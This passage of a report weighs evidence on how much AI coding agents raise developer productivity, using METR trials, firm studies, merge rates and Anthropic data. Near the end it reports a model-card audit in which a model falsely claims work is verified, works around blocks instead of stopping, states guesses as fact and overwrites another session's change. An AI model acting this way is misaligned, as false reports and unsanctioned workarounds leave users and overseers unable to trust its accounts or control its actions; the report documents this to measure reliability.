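METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. The language model's estimates were usually longer than people's, and the transcripts don't cover the rest of the working day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done. People also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests, about half of the estimated time without AI was for work that the staff member would not have done. When an agent takes ten minutes to build a convenient chart that would have taken its user five hours, it has not saved five hours if the user could have managed without the chart.

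Running more agents does not remove the need for supervision either. In the maintainer's example, each successful fix takes 16 minutes to request and review. Even if agents never failed and the maintainer never waited, the maintainer could complete at most 1.9 times as many fixes as by hand. To gain more, the maintainer has to check less carefully or hand over bigger jobs that take much less time to check than to do. Newer agents make handing over bigger jobs more realistic. Delegating a 20-hour task that needs an hour of instructions and two hours of review would save 17 hours, but neither of METR's trials had many tasks of that size.

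### More code, but not as much more finished software

Companies can study many more developers than METR could pay, but they rarely know how long each task would have taken without AI. They usually count code or pull requests instead.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. It estimates that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The increase lasted throughout the study, so it was not just a novelty effect. Most of these engineers could already use AI in their code editors, so the 24% reflects what agents added to existing tools. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, which could bias the estimate, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the result because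 it owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

Randomised field experiments at companies have had mixed results. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite some that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found a significant increase. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites experiments by Cui and colleagues in which output rose by 26% on average, and by more among developers who had joined recently. The larger increase among recent joiners fits the maintainer's example, where people who knew the code less well had more to gain.

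The number of pull requests can rise even if developers do no more useful work. For example, a contributor could split the two-line fix for Django's username bug into two pull requests. Line counts are even easier to inflate, because AI may use more code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour the work was forecast to take, but they took 19% longer. That is roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked, so line counts would have suggested that AI made the developers more productive even though it slowed them down.

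Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared code with finished work using records from 718 firms up to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later or not at all, and looked separately at agents and at assistants, which suggest code as a person types. They counted two kinds of finished work: issues, which firms close once the code is in use, and larger projects.

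| Measure | Change after adopting assistants | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished issues and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

For agents, the data rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms were completing bigger issues, which would hide a real gain. Their explanation is that review became a bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If colleagues can properly review 100 pull requests a week and receive 123, they will have to delay the extra 23 or review them less carefully.

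These are averages across firms where some engineers hardly used the tools, and the data end before the strongest models of 2026 came out. Firms may also reorganise their reviews over time. But the study is the best evidence so far that a large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in working software.

### Agents' pull requests in public projects

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those merged needed no further changes. So 46% of all the pull requests were merged as submitted, and another 38% were merged after revision.

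These rates are much higher than in METR's blind review, where maintainers accepted about 39% of code that had passed the tests. But those maintainers judged first attempts at benchmark tasks, whereas developers in the public projects picked tasks that seemed suitable, could discard bad attempts before anyone saw them, and could respond to comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than human ones, even when the authors and projects were the same.

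Other samples give much lower rates. Many studies use AIDev, a collection that now has 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories. *VeeReview* (2026) cites one such study, which found that projects rejected 46.4% of the fixes agents proposed. Rejection didn't always mean the code was bad, because reviewers often abandoned a pull request, or someone else had already submitted the same change.

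Acceptance also depends heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow or wasteful code. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The second group may have had better instructions, easier problems or more lenient reviewers, but the merge rate alone doesn't show which.

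The choice of tasks can even reverse a comparison between two agents. In this invented example, each agent submits 100 pull requests.

| | Documentation changes merged | Bug fixes merged | Total merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82% |
| Agent B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 63% |

Agent B has a higher merge rate on both kinds of work but a much lower one overall, because its users give it more of the difficult kind. If developers learn to trust an agent with harder tasks, its merge rate can fall even as it becomes more useful.

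Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, tracked 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. The first group tested somewhat more after agents arrived and wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so a rising merge rate may partly reflect reviewers becoming more lenient in general. But Chen and Stratton found that reviews got slower inside firms, so open-source projects may be a poor guide to how long a company will take to merge an agent's work.

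None of these merge rates show how many merged changes projects later had to repair or undo. The closest evidence is a study of projects that adopted Cursor, described in *Agentic Much?* (2026). Those projects produced code faster in the first two months, but code complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers increased over time. If the added complexity slows later work, it offsets some of the early gain in speed.

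### Evidence from inside Anthropic

AI companies use the strongest models earlier and more heavily than almost anyone else. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and in the second quarter of that year each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view with which some colleagues disagree, estimated what the eightfold increase in code implies for total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic model puts their total output at 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the old level. This assumes that each line is as useful as before, but data from METR's first trial suggest that AI-assisted code for the same work might be 1.2 to 2.6 times as long. With a factor of 1.83, the real increase in code would be 4.4 times, and total output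 about 2.1 times the old level. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but it would be lower if researchers now produce a lot of code that hardly matters.

Staff surveys don't settle the question. In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that their output had increased fourfold, but METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be very wrong. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

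In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of AI progress instead. METR staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

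This is evidence that AI helps some of its heaviest users a great deal, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores track real work. The main public measurement, a 1.9-fold acceleration, comes from an index that combines many benchmark results into one number, so it is open to the same doubt about whether benchmark gains carry over to ordinary software projects. METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain. METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so the public has to trust METR's judgement.

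For section 2.3.3 of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model card, Anthropic had Claude search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. The section gives examples from five groups of mistakes.

| Kind of failure | Uses out of 886 |
|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
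| Ignored an instruction or a required step | 4 |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 |

In the case of the claimed end-to-end test, an employee asked the model to change a program that produces revenue reports. The model checked the code without running it and reported the work as "verified end-to-end". The employee immediately ran the program and got an error. When the model wrongly called a software release healthy, it had searched for one type of error while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated.

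False reports of finished or verified work occurred in about one use in 55, which affects how much a user has to check. If a check takes five minutes, a user who checks every time spends more than four and a half hours for each false report caught. That is worthwhile before a payment system goes live, but probably not for a throwaway chart. The true rate may be higher, since Claude searched for the cases and could have missed some.

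Anthropic also describes sessions of roughly median value, most of which it considers largely successful. In one, an engineer asked the model to translate a set of safety test questions into six languages. The translation worked, but the model overwrote a change that another Claude session had just saved. It also presented the final code as tested, although it had edited the code after the test, and the engineer had to press it to run the final version. Mistakes like these reduce the gain from parallel agents, because someone must check each additional agent's reports, and its changes can conflict with those of the other agents.

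### Do benchmark rankings match real use?

Benchmark scores and usefulness appear to have risen together over successive generations of models. In METR's first trial, the 16 developers took 19% longer with AI. In the second, the ten who returned took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the best benchmark scores had risen by then. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly and the groups differ, so this is weak evidence that usefulness rose at all, and it cannot show whether usefulness rose as fast as the scores.

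*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) compared five agents and found that projects merged 83% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 45% of those from GitHub's Copilot. Codex also led in most kinds of task, so differences in the mix of tasks each agent was given, such as documentation or bug fixes, are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But Codex users can review the result before they open a pull request, and if they discard failures at that stage, the merge rate will be higher than the agent's actual success rate. The study also ranks products, each with its own harness and users, so readers can't directly compare its merge rates with the models' benchmark scores.

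The more controlled evidence is either small in scale, like METR's maintainer review, or from an interested party, like Cursor's comparison of its own benchmark with its customers' experience. In METR's review, GPT-5 ranked much lower than it did on the tests. No published study appears to have randomly assigned real tasks to several models and compared the resulting ranking with a benchmark's.

Such a study would need about 1,500 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between merge rates of 60% and 65%. METR's first trial had 246 tasks in total. AIDev has more than enough pull requests, but developers chose which agent got which task.
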